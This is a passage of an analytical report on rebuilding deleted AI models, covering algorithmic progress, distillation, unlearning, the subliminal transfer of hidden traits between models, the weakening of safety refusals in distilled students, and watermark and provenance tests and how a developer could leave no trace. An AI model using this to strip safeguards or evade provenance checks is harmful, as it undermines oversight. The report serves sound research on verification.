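where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the part of the loss that no model can remove. It then assumes that better methods have the same effect as a larger network and more data, and that this effect grows exponentially with time. Fitting the formula to published models gives the rate of progress, which comes to about 3 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of between roughly 3 and 4 times a year. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because one of them comes from the falling price of running models and not from the compute used to train them.

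The highest rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025. It measures the capability of models released between 2023 and 2025 with an index of ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen scores on the index, it picks out the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them, and fits a line through them to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The median rate is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. Some lines rest on only two or three models, and the rates for single scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The post's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

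A commenter objected that the result depended on two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. A new calculation without them gave estimates of 16 and 44 times a year, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The commenter still thought the estimates were too high, partly because developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, but agreed that 3 times a year was too low.

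The low and high estimates measure different things. The figure of 3 leaves out post-training, which has improved a great deal since 2023. The higher figures also include the gains later developers get from existing models through distillation and generated data. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and needed 3 per cent of the compute. Calculations like this leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

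Some improvements save more compute in larger training runs, which also complicates measuring progress. An Epoch AI post describes an experiment in which the modern transformer design cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, compared with an older type of network called an LSTM. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from larger training runs rather than new ideas. The post's author, giving a personal view rather than Epoch AI's, guesses that progress is around 10 times a year with post-training included, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

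The higher estimates are the relevant ones for a custodian, because it wants to regain a capability that already exists and may use other developers' models to do so. The custodian gains less if its old recipe already used the most efficient methods than if that recipe wasted compute.

Even so, the last row of the table is hard to believe for a model with broad knowledge. A budget of 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP would train a network with a billion parameters on about 460 billion tokens, but small networks can store few facts. Epoch AI also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much newer OpenAI model trained with about the same compute. Its higher score on MMLU, a knowledge test, implies progress of only 2 to 5 times a year. The faster rates are more plausible for narrow skills such as competition mathematics, where a small model can do well with the right training text.

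### If research stops

If all research on training methods stopped, the compute needed to retrain a model would stay where it was. A custodian could still use every improvement known by then, including those discovered after it trained its original model. Faster chips would still shorten the rebuild, and existing models could still serve as teachers.

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months, because research would otherwise let developers train ever more capable models within a treaty's limit on training compute. He notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research.

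One company's promise to delete one model has almost no effect on any of this. Other developers continue their research, and the company benefits from whatever they publish.

### Whether the know-how could be lost

The formula assumes that someone still knows how to carry out the training. For nuclear weapons, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that this kind of skill can disappear. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives their definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge has not been written down, and perhaps cannot be, so people have to learn it from each other or through practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified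 sense be uninvented, and building them again would be more like reinventing them than copying them.

MacKenzie and Spinardi summarised the history in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and the project had top priority, but they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. This was partly because they had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several of its scientists had worked on the original bomb. American weapons designers later used computer programs of up to a million lines, but told MacKenzie and Spinardi that these did not replace human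 judgement.

An American experiment points the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* says a weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of the field to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but only on paper, and much of the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe is in engineering and construction. A weapons programme also needs more than knowledge. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and a test site among the requirements. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) likewise treats losing tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament permanent, alongside dismantling materials and institutions.

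The argument is weaker for AI because much of the know-how is in code. Training code carries out most of the training itself, whereas people still have to build a bomb from its design. A developer can also check whether its staff still understand the code by first training a small model, which takes little compute. Teams outside DeepSeek had usable versions of its reinforcement learning method within months, although they could start from public base models.

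Some judgement is still necessary. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* lists stable infrastructure and changes to the network's design among the many things a competitive model required. Two of the fifty *PolyPythias* runs went wrong even though the recipe was the same. When that happens in a run that costs many millions of dollars, someone has to recognise the problem and decide what to do. Old code may also need changes before it works on new chips. A developer that had lost its whole team would therefore take longer than the formula predicts, but there is no good measurement of how much longer.

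MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument also depends on practice stopping. A company that deletes one model normally keeps training others, so its staff keep their skills. Only a long, general halt to training would create the conditions MacKenzie and Spinardi describe.

Even then, AI models could preserve some of the know-how. They already do part of the research. Claude, for instance, gave substantial help with the analysis in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. A model that can write training code and find faults in a failing run can pass on skills that would once have left with the staff, and its developer can make as many copies of it as they want. A custodian that deleted its only capable model would lose this help, but could still use someone else's open-weight model.

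## How much of the capability survives

Comparing weights files cannot show whether an old capability has returned, so someone has to test the new model, and the result depends heavily on which test they use.

### What "the same capability" can mean

The loosest standard is equal scores on published benchmarks. These are easy to run and agree on, but a developer can train on text that resembles them. Matching the old model on unfamiliar tasks, or on long tasks with many steps, is harder. Another standard is equal reliability, meaning the new model succeeds as often as the old one when each repeats a task. If a commitment concerns a single harm, all that matters is whether the new model can cause it.

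A student can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the teacher gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time and the student 97 per cent. On single-step questions they are hard to tell apart. On a task of 50 steps where any mistake is fatal, their chances of success are

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61 and 0.97^50 ≈ 0.22.

The student keeps 98 per cent of the teacher's score on the short test but little more than a third on the long one. Real models sometimes correct their mistakes, so the calculation is only a rough estimate.

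A similar gap can appear when a task combines skills. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distilled coding and reading long documents into one student with 8 billion parameters. The student improved at both, but its score on questions about long stretches of code, which need both skills, stayed at 44 per cent. Its two teachers scored 50 and 58 per cent.

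Raw scores can also flatter a student whose base model could already do part of the test. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate, in one of their experiments, the share of the teacher's advantage that the student gained:

(student − base) ÷ (teacher − base).

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults to repair, the base model scored 6.63 per cent, the student 8.05 and the teacher 9.84. The student's score was 82 per cent of the teacher's, but its improvement over the base model was only 44 per cent as large.

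None of these standards requires the two models to give the same answers. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that student image classifiers often disagreed with their teachers, even when the students were large enough to match them perfectly. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between how closely a student agreed with its teacher and how well it performed. Two models trained with the same recipe also differ in their individual answers. A student can therefore restore a capability without being a faithful copy, so differing answers alone would not prove that the capability was gone.

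### The imitation models of 2023

In early 2023, several groups trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed that it reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues checked such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had posted online.

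About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70 per cent of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But training on the conversations did not improve the students' scores on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, and some scores fell.

The student models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did the same 13 per cent of the time before it was trained on ChatGPT's outputs and 81 per cent of the time afterwards. ChatGPT, when asked again, used a list 83 per cent of the time. The student models also sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT, and the crowd workers often missed the models' factual errors.

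Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. Training the base model on the general conversations lowered its score to 15, but training it on about 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test raised its score to 27, closing nearly two thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model would help far more than additional imitation data.

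Distillation from written reasoning has since overturned part of this, though the point about base models has held up. Models distilled from R1 did well on competition mathematics, where a confident tone does not raise the score. They learned from reasoning that had been checked, and they started from much stronger base models than those of 2023.

Weak base models still tend to copy the surface features of reasoning examples. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that stronger models learned useful habits from long reasoning, such as backtracking when an approach fails, even when the examples came from a simple arithmetic game, while weaker models only became wordier.

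### Unfamiliar problems

Wang and colleagues also tested whether on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own answers, carries over to problems harder than those in training. In a small controlled experiment, which they ran first, a teacher learned from arithmetic problems that needed 11 to 14 operations, and a student learned from the teacher on the same problems. The student gained 93 to 96 per cent of the teacher's advantage on problems of that length, and 76 to 86 per cent on problems with 15 to 17 operations, which neither had trained on.

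The main experiments used Qwen3-8B as the student and mathematics as the subject. The first teachers were copies of the same model, each specialised by reinforcement learning on one set of problems. On familiar kinds of test, the students averaged 97 per cent of their teachers' scores. On harder competitions, the students scored 8.6 points below their starting level. The teachers had lost 11.4 points, so some of the students' loss may have come from them.

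The size of these losses depends partly on how Wang and colleagues sorted the tests. They counted a test as familiar if every specialised teacher kept more than 97 per cent of the base model's score on it, so on every other test at least one teacher had kept 97 per cent or less.

A second experiment avoids some of this problem because its teacher, Qwen3-32B, was generally better than the student, including on the harder competitions. The student again nearly matched the teacher on familiar tests, and its scores on the harder ones again fell, though by only 3 points. The narrow training text seems to have largely caused this drop. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the school mathematics problems with more varied reasoning problems, the student beat its starting level on all five tests.

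That student also matched the teacher on two AIME competitions and beat it on a third test, 100 per cent to 95. On the AIME problems, though, a model got credit if any of its eight attempts was correct, so equal scores don't mean the two models are equally reliable.

A custodian can easily remedy this kind of loss by running the old model on a broad mixture of text. An outsider who collects answers on one subject is more likely to end up with a model that does well on that subject and slightly worse on others.

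### Long tasks with tools

Agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, are a harder test of a student. Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, recorded GPT-4.1 as it solved mathematics problems with code and looked up facts on the web. They trained small models on 3,000 records of each kind of task. The students learned to use the tools, but on hard tasks they often got stuck and repeated a search that had already failed.

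Cao and colleagues measured repetition by comparing each step in a task with all the earlier ones, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Some students scored almost 0.9. Students repeated themselves more than the teacher did, even on tasks from the training set, and the gap grew with longer tasks and smaller students. The researchers reduced it by having students attempt the tasks themselves and penalising repetition, which suggests that some of the weakness comes from the training method. Their students had at most 8 billion parameters, so a custodian that trained a much larger student might see far less repetition.

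Other results are more favourable to the student. *ActionOPD* (2026) reports that students with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained an average of 3.3 to 6.9 points over their base models on four agent benchmarks they were not trained on. A better teacher and a larger student both gave higher scores. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) starts with models that reason well on single questions but do poorly on long tasks, and teaches them the teacher's way of working from its actions, without its reasoning. Hiding a model's reasoning may therefore protect its agent skills less well than its mathematical ones, because customers usually have to see its actions.

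### Leaving an ability behind

A student normally learns what its teacher does, which may be less than the teacher could do. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used this difference to remove abilities from a model in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Developers can suppress an ability by further training, called unlearning, but the ability tends to return after a little fine-tuning because much of it remains in the weights.

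Lee and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They suppressed its Korean with standard unlearning methods, then used it as the teacher for a network of the same design with random starting weights. The student learned English but almost no Korean. They then tried to restore the Korean by training both models on Korean text for up to 500 steps. The teacher recovered it quickly, but the student learned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. The researchers found the same pattern with a model that kept addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division.

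Another experiment shows why the random start matters. Lee and colleagues trained the original bilingual model to match the outputs of an English-only model until the two behaved almost identically. The original model still relearned Korean much faster than a randomly initialized student trained on the same outputs.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights with noise and repairing it by distillation. The new starting weights were

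(1 − α) × old weights + α × β × noise,

where α sets how much of the old model to replace and β the strength of the noise. A higher α made the ability harder to restore and the repair more expensive. At its strongest, this matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data for 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. Results were less clear in a more realistic test with a 2-billion-parameter model and questions related to biological and cyber weapons. The treated model resisted relearning better, but its score on general knowledge fell by about 5 per cent, and some other methods offered a similar balance.

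A custodian could use this method to keep a useful student while deleting a dangerous original. Anyone relying on the custodian's promise to do this would need evidence that the teacher's ability was suppressed before distillation and that the original weights were deleted. The method does not protect against an outsider whose own base model already has the ability.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

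A student can also learn things that its training text does not appear to contain, as Cloud and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) recounts that paper's main experiment, in which a model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too, even though the researchers had filtered out any reference to owls. According to *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), harmful behaviour can spread in the same way, and the effect is particularly strong when teacher and student share a base model.

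Blank and colleagues traced most of the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. The instruction shifts the teacher's activations in that direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes, and training on those numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Different models represent a concept differently, so the traces of one model's preference have little effect on another. The direction Blank and colleagues found for a trait in an OLMo model did not help predict text from a Qwen model with the same trait.

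A student model can sometimes pick up a teacher's preference even when the two started from different weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports thousands of experiments with small Pythia models. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control model, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points, though a few of these students changed a great deal, one by 61 points.

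Lee's students failed to pick up a suppressed ability, while Cloud's picked up a hidden preference. These results are compatible because the experiments differed in two ways. Cloud's student had the same starting weights as its teacher, so training on small changes in the teacher's output could move the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's. Lee's fresh student did not share its teacher's starting weights. Lee's student also had more to learn, since learning Korean from scratch takes a much larger change than coming to prefer owls does for a model that already knows what they are. Tang found weak effects between different models, which suggests that a fresh student may still pick up some minor traits, though nothing on the scale of a language.

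A custodian's choice of starting weights therefore matters as much as its choice of text. If the custodian trains the student from the same base model as the old model, the student may pick up traits that nobody reading the text would notice. Tang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation also transmits preferences, and that a few hundred different texts, used repeatedly, had about 90 per cent of the effect of 20,000.

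### Whether safeguards are lost

Anthropic states flatly that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards. Independent experiments are a better guide.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into three small models that already refused most harmful requests, using 15,000 harmless instructions. They formatted the text either as a chat, with markers that separate user from model, or as plain text. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on the test where each student worsened most. The last column is for students trained on the same data in chat format without a teacher.

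| Student | Before | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain text | Chat format, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 12.2 | 39.8 | 29.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 16.0 | 51.4 | 19.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 17.7 | 30.8 | 17.8 | 31.9 |

Safeguards can weaken even when the training text contains nothing harmful. But in Gemma and Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning weakened them as much as distillation did, so the teacher was not the main cause. Training on plain text avoided most of the loss in those two models. On some other tests, the students barely changed.

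Larger comparisons suggest the same thing. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that safeguards weakened systematically in models distilled for reasoning, including R1's students, and Ren and colleagues found that safety declined as reasoning improved. The results in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) are more mixed. Distilled models gave stereotyped answers about twice as often as ordinary instruction-following models (10.5 per cent against 4.9), but they were better at withholding private information.

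Safeguards can also pass from teacher to student. The imitation models of 2023 became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, because the conversations included its refusals. Deliberate attempts to transfer safeguards have had uneven results. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students trained on a teacher's reasoning about safety still fell short of the teacher. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that students trained on a teacher's safe refusals became easier to misuse.

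Anthropic's claim is therefore too absolute, but it is usually true when someone collects only useful answers. A student model may be weaker than its teacher overall but more dangerous in practice, because it refuses fewer requests. Filters that a provider runs alongside its model are separate software, so the student does not inherit them.

### The three routes compared

| Route | Breadth | Reliability | Ceiling |
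|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation by the custodian | As broad as the text it runs through both models | Close to the teacher on familiar tasks, less certain on unfamiliar and long ones | Near the teacher's level, unless the student has other sources of skill |
| Stored outputs | Limited to what the custodian saved | Probably lower, since the teacher can no longer correct new mistakes | Much the same, though harder to reach |
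| Retained recipe | Everything the original training covered | About the same as the original, with some variation between runs | Not tied to the old model |

Retraining is the most faithful method because it repeats the process that gave the original model its abilities, including ones nobody tested or saved. The new model can also exceed the lost one, since the developer can add data, compute and better methods. Distillation is much cheaper and good enough for many purposes. Little is lost if the custodian wants only a narrow skill, but distillation is riskier for a general model that has to work alone for hours.

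A student can sometimes surpass its teacher. It may start from a base model that knows things the teacher does not, learn from several teachers with different strengths, or train only on the teacher's correct answers. In one of Wang's experiments, the student trained partly on mathematics scored by a specialised teacher and partly on coding prompts scored by its original base model, which helped it keep its earlier skills. It did better on the 2025 AIME problems than both the teacher and the base model.

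In *Learning beyond Teacher*, the student learns to exaggerate the changes that reinforcement learning made to the teacher. Where a token became more or less likely in the teacher than in an earlier model, the student shifts its own probability in the same direction by a larger amount. This consistently outperformed ordinary on-policy distillation in mathematics and coding. With a smaller student, it worked best when the researchers measured the shift from the teacher's own base model before reinforcement learning, which a custodian often has but an outsider usually lacks.

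A custodian can also continue with reinforcement learning once the student has caught up with the teacher. The student then improves through its own attempts and no longer depends on what the old model could do. This requires practice environments and graders, so the custodian must have kept at least that part of the training recipe.

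## Whether a new model can be traced to the old one

Suppose a developer deletes a model as promised and a year later releases another with much the same capabilities. If the promise also covered derived models, an inspector must find out whether the new model learned from the old one. Capability scores can't settle this, because independent training can produce the same scores. Account records can link an outsider to a teacher model, but a developer can query its own model without an account. The inspector could ask to examine the training run. Researchers have also devised tests that need only the models or their text.

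### Comparing weights

The simplest check compares the two models' checksums, which are short numbers that software computes from a file's contents. Changing a single weight gives a different checksum, so this check finds only exact copies.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces tests that also find modified copies. Each layer of a network contains thousands of hidden units in an arbitrary order, and shuffling them along with their connections would leave the model's answers unchanged. Two networks that started from different random weights should therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps most units where they were. One test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. The result is a p-value, the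 probability of a match at least this close if the two models had started from separate random weights.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter design and identified all 69 related pairs. Developers had copied one of the related models from Llama 2 and then trained it on 750 billion more tokens, over a third of the number used to train Llama 2. A second version of the test still works when someone has shuffled a model's units or changed its design. It identified which layers Meta had reused from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in a smaller one.

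A student trained from fresh random weights would count as independent under these tests. Zhu and colleagues define independence by the starting weights alone, so it doesn't matter that the student learned from the other model's outputs. When they trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random weights, the tests showed no sign of a relationship.

A student that started from the same base model as the old one would fail the test, but the shared base would be enough to explain that. The inspector also needs the old weights for the comparison, and the custodian has deleted them. Since the test gives a separate result for each layer, an independent body might be able to keep a single layer of the old model for comparison, which nobody could run as a model.

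### Comparing answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that works through an ordinary interface. The tester sends the same short random prompts to the new model and its suspected parent and counts how often they produce the same next token. Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the tester compares the new model with several control models in the same way. If the new model agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any control, the tester concludes that it derives from that parent.

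They tried this on over 600 public models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 3,000 prompts per model. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the matches the test reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models (its recall). These results depended on a good choice of controls. With only four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55 per cent on one collection of models and below 10 per cent on another, which included many specialised models. With more prompts, the test found more of the derived models but also produced more false matches.

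Nikolić and colleagues designed the test for fine-tuning and similar changes, which keep most of the parent's weights. They did not test students trained from scratch, which might agree with their teachers much less on random prompts, so an inspector can learn little about distillation from these error rates.

### Identifying the teacher

Other tests start from a list of possible teachers. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 students on text from five open models and tried to match each student to its teacher. Comparing the similarity of student and teacher texts worked barely better than guessing. The teachers also didn't reliably predict their own students' text better than other students' text.

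Grammar was more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues listed common sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb, and trained a simple classifier to identify a model's teacher from them. It was right roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20 per cent by chance. However, it had to choose one of five teachers, so it would have named one even for a model that had no teacher.

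Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the suspect with an earlier model from the same family. For each answer from a possible teacher, they calculate

score = ℓ_R − ℓ_S,

where ℓ_S is the suspect's average loss on that answer and ℓ_R is the earlier model's. Suppose the earlier model has a loss of 0.90 on teacher A's answers and 0.50 on teacher B's, and the suspect has 0.60 and 0.45. The suspect predicts B's answers better, but only because they are easier. It has improved by 0.30 on A's answers and only 0.05 on B's, which points to A.

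This method identified the correct teacher from four possibilities for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues had trained and set aside for testing. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The method also picked R1 from a list of ten candidates when tested on seven public models known to have learned from R1's text. It never picked R1 when the testers had only R1's final answers, without its reasoning.

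Telling whether a model had any of the listed teachers is harder, because the tester has to decide how large a lead counts as evidence. When Rawat and colleagues set this threshold using other students of the same teachers, the method was right in 63 of 76 cases. It identified no false teachers in 19 trials with the real teacher removed from the list. For teachers not used to set the threshold, it was right in only 46 of 76 cases and identified a false teacher in 5 of the 19 trials.

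An inspector who knows in advance which model the custodian will delete could prepare a test for whether a new model was distilled from it. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) train two groups of example models, one on the reasoning of the old model (the teacher) and the other only on reference answers. They then measure how well the suspect model predicts the teacher's text and check which group it resembles. The test identified every student at a threshold meant to flag 2 per cent of independent models, but Chen and Du tried only one combination of teacher and student.

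It is unclear how well such traces survive paraphrasing or a mixture of teachers, and Rawat and colleagues tested neither. If one model rewrites another's answers before a student trains on them, they do not know whether their method would identify the original author, the rewriter or neither. Even an unusual prompt format caused problems. After a teacher had answered in one, the method identified that teacher for only two of four students, or three once the testers had adapted the comparison text to each student's style.

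The method also requires the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to text the tester chooses. If the developer withholds these, an inspector would need the developer's cooperation or a right of access.

### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can make its text easier to trace by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method in which software uses a secret key and the preceding text to mark part of the vocabulary as "green" before each token, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. One sample passage contained 28, when 9 would be expected by chance.

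Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a student model trained on watermarked text acquires a faint preference for the tokens the watermark favors. They had one Llama model write 100,000 questions and answers, then trained an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked text.

An ordinary watermark check on the student's text was ineffective. The watermark favors different tokens depending on the tokens just before them, so the student picks up the preference only for combinations of preceding tokens that appeared in its training text. Sander and colleagues therefore gave the student prompts like the ones behind the training text. They counted only tokens that followed combinations found in the teacher's text, and counted repeated cases only once.

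If a quarter of tokens are green by chance, 10,000 tokens from an independent model should include about 2,500 green ones, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 43.

A count of 2,700 would be 4.6 standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance about twice in a million tests.

Sander and colleagues got p-values below one in 100,000 with only 5 per cent of the training text watermarked when they had access to the student's weights. They needed about 10 per cent when they had access only to its answers. If the provider had kept everything the teacher wrote for the student, 1 per cent was enough in both cases.

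Further training weakens the trace. In one test, a second round of training on human-written text raised the p-value from about 10^−15 to 10^−8, which is still strong evidence. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) had already reported that models which learned to write watermarked text could stop doing so after fine-tuning on normal text.

The answers-only version of the test is also fragile. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) found in *Watermark Basins* that it becomes much weaker when the watermark depends on more of the preceding tokens, or when the teacher nearly always picks its most likely token. Their alternative calculates how training on the suspect's answers would begin to shift the weights of a small separate model, then does the same for teacher text marked with the real key and with many decoy keys. After removing the shifts that unrelated models also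 cause, they rank the keys by how well their shifts match the suspect's. With 999 decoys, the real key would rank first for an independent model in only 1 in 1,000 tests.

They tried this on 1,200 students of one teacher, all trained on mathematics. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it detected 79 per cent of students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45 per cent when it depended on three. The earlier test detected 29 per cent and 1.3 per cent respectively. The trace survived compression of the student and further reinforcement learning. More training on unmarked text made the trace harder to detect from the student's answers, but it was still easy to find in the weights.

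This could help providers trace outsiders. Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026.

### Planted facts

A fingerprint is something distinctive that a text's owner plants in it so that it can later be detected in a model trained on that text. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) plant passages that give several invented details about something that does not exist. These passages read like ordinary text, so filters are less likely to remove them than strange strings of characters. A tester can then question a suspect model about the invented subject through an ordinary interface. Models memorized the invented details better when the passages were longer, more frequent and more varied.

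Suppose someone plants ten facts about an imaginary lighthouse and later asks ten questions with four plausible answers each. An independent model that guesses has a chance of

(1/4)^10 ≈ 1 in a million

of getting them all right. This assumes that the passages have not spread to the public web, where any developer could collect them.

Cui and colleagues had copyrighted text in mind, but a provider could also plant such facts in its model's answers. The facts would probably not reach a student model whose developer kept only the mathematics and code. A provider that wants accurate answers also can't plant many of them.

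### The custodian's unmarked text

Like the defences at the interface, watermarks and planted facts work only against outsiders. A custodian can leave them out of the text it uses to train a new model. Software separate from the old model's weights adds the watermark while choosing each token, so the custodian can turn that software off or train the new model on the old model's original probabilities.

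A commitment could require the custodian to watermark everything its model writes, including text for internal use. But an inspector would have to monitor the model constantly to check this, and text generated and stored before the commitment might have no watermark. Finding no trace of a watermark in a new model is therefore very weak evidence that the custodian didn't train it on the old model's output.

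### Innocent resemblance

Tests that do not rely on deliberate marks may detect similarities that arose without intentional copying. A new model can pick up an older one's habits from model-written web pages, even if its developer never queried the older model. Models trained on similar data or for the same specialised task may also resemble each other.

Rawat and colleagues' results for R1 show how hard it can be to interpret a match. Their method ranked OpenAI's o1 and an Alibaba model near the top of its list of possible teachers, and a separate test found signs of o1's unusual tendency to use certain special characters. But they compared R1 with an earlier DeepSeek model that was much smaller, so the two differed in many ways. The OpenAI answers in DeepSeek's web data could also explain the match. The special-character test gave weak positive results for three Gemma models that the researchers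 did not expect to have learned from o1.

The results for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open-weight models, were even stranger, with R1 and the Alibaba model ranking highest, above o1. Those two models may have learned from o1, and o1's hidden reasoning puts it at a disadvantage in the comparison. Rawat and colleagues call all these findings preliminary.

### What the inspector has to keep

Most of these tests need something from the old model, which someone has to collect before the custodian deletes it.

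| Test | What must be kept from the old model | Access to the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison | At least some of its weights | Weights |
| Answer comparison | Its next tokens for a fixed set of prompts | Answers |
| Teacher identification by loss | Answers with full reasoning | Probabilities for chosen text |
| Watermark test | The secret key and samples of watermarked text | Answers, or weights for a stronger test |
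| Planted facts | A list of the facts | Answers |

The inspector should generate this material from the old model, since a custodian could otherwise hand over text from a different one. Chang's test would require generating samples with the real key and each decoy key while the old model still existed. It would also require separate samples for each skill the inspector might later want to check.

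The reference text is a set of stored outputs, which could also be used to train a new model. Rawat and colleagues used about 200 prompts at a time, but Muennighoff and colleagues substantially improved a student model's mathematics with only 1,000 well-chosen answers. A collection that was large enough to cover many skills and included the reasoning could help someone rebuild the capability that the deletion was meant to remove. An independent body would therefore have to hold the reference text, and shorter samples would be safer.

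### How much an accusation is worth

Even a fairly accurate test can produce many false accusations if few of the tested models are students. Suppose a test flags 90 per cent of students and 5 per cent of independent models, and one model in ten is a student. Among 1,000 models, it flags 90 of the 100 students and 45 of the 900 independent models. The share of accusations that are correct is

90 ÷ (90 + 45) = 2/3.

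If only one model in a hundred were a student, the share of positive results that are correct would fall to about 15 per cent. An inspector investigating a single developer has to use other evidence to estimate the probability, before testing, that the developer trained a student. Such evidence includes whether the developer had a motive and kept a stock of the old model's text. If that probability were 50 per cent, a positive result would be right about 95 per cent of the time.

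The precision that Nikolić and colleagues report has the same limitation. In one of their two collections, 383 of the 531 models were derived from others, so the test would probably be less precise where derived models are rare.

A very low false-positive rate makes accusations much more likely to be correct. If one model in ten were a student, Chang's detection rate of 79 per cent and false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would make almost 99 per cent of accusations correct. But the test would still miss about a fifth of the students, and over half with the three-token watermark, even if every teacher had watermarked its text.

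### Models retrained from a recipe

A developer that repeats the original training from its recipe may use no outputs of the old model. The new model would then contain no watermark or planted facts from the old one, and its weights would test as independent, as they did in the experiment with two OLMo models. If the recipe includes answers generated by the old model, as DeepSeek's recipe for R1 did, some trace might appear.

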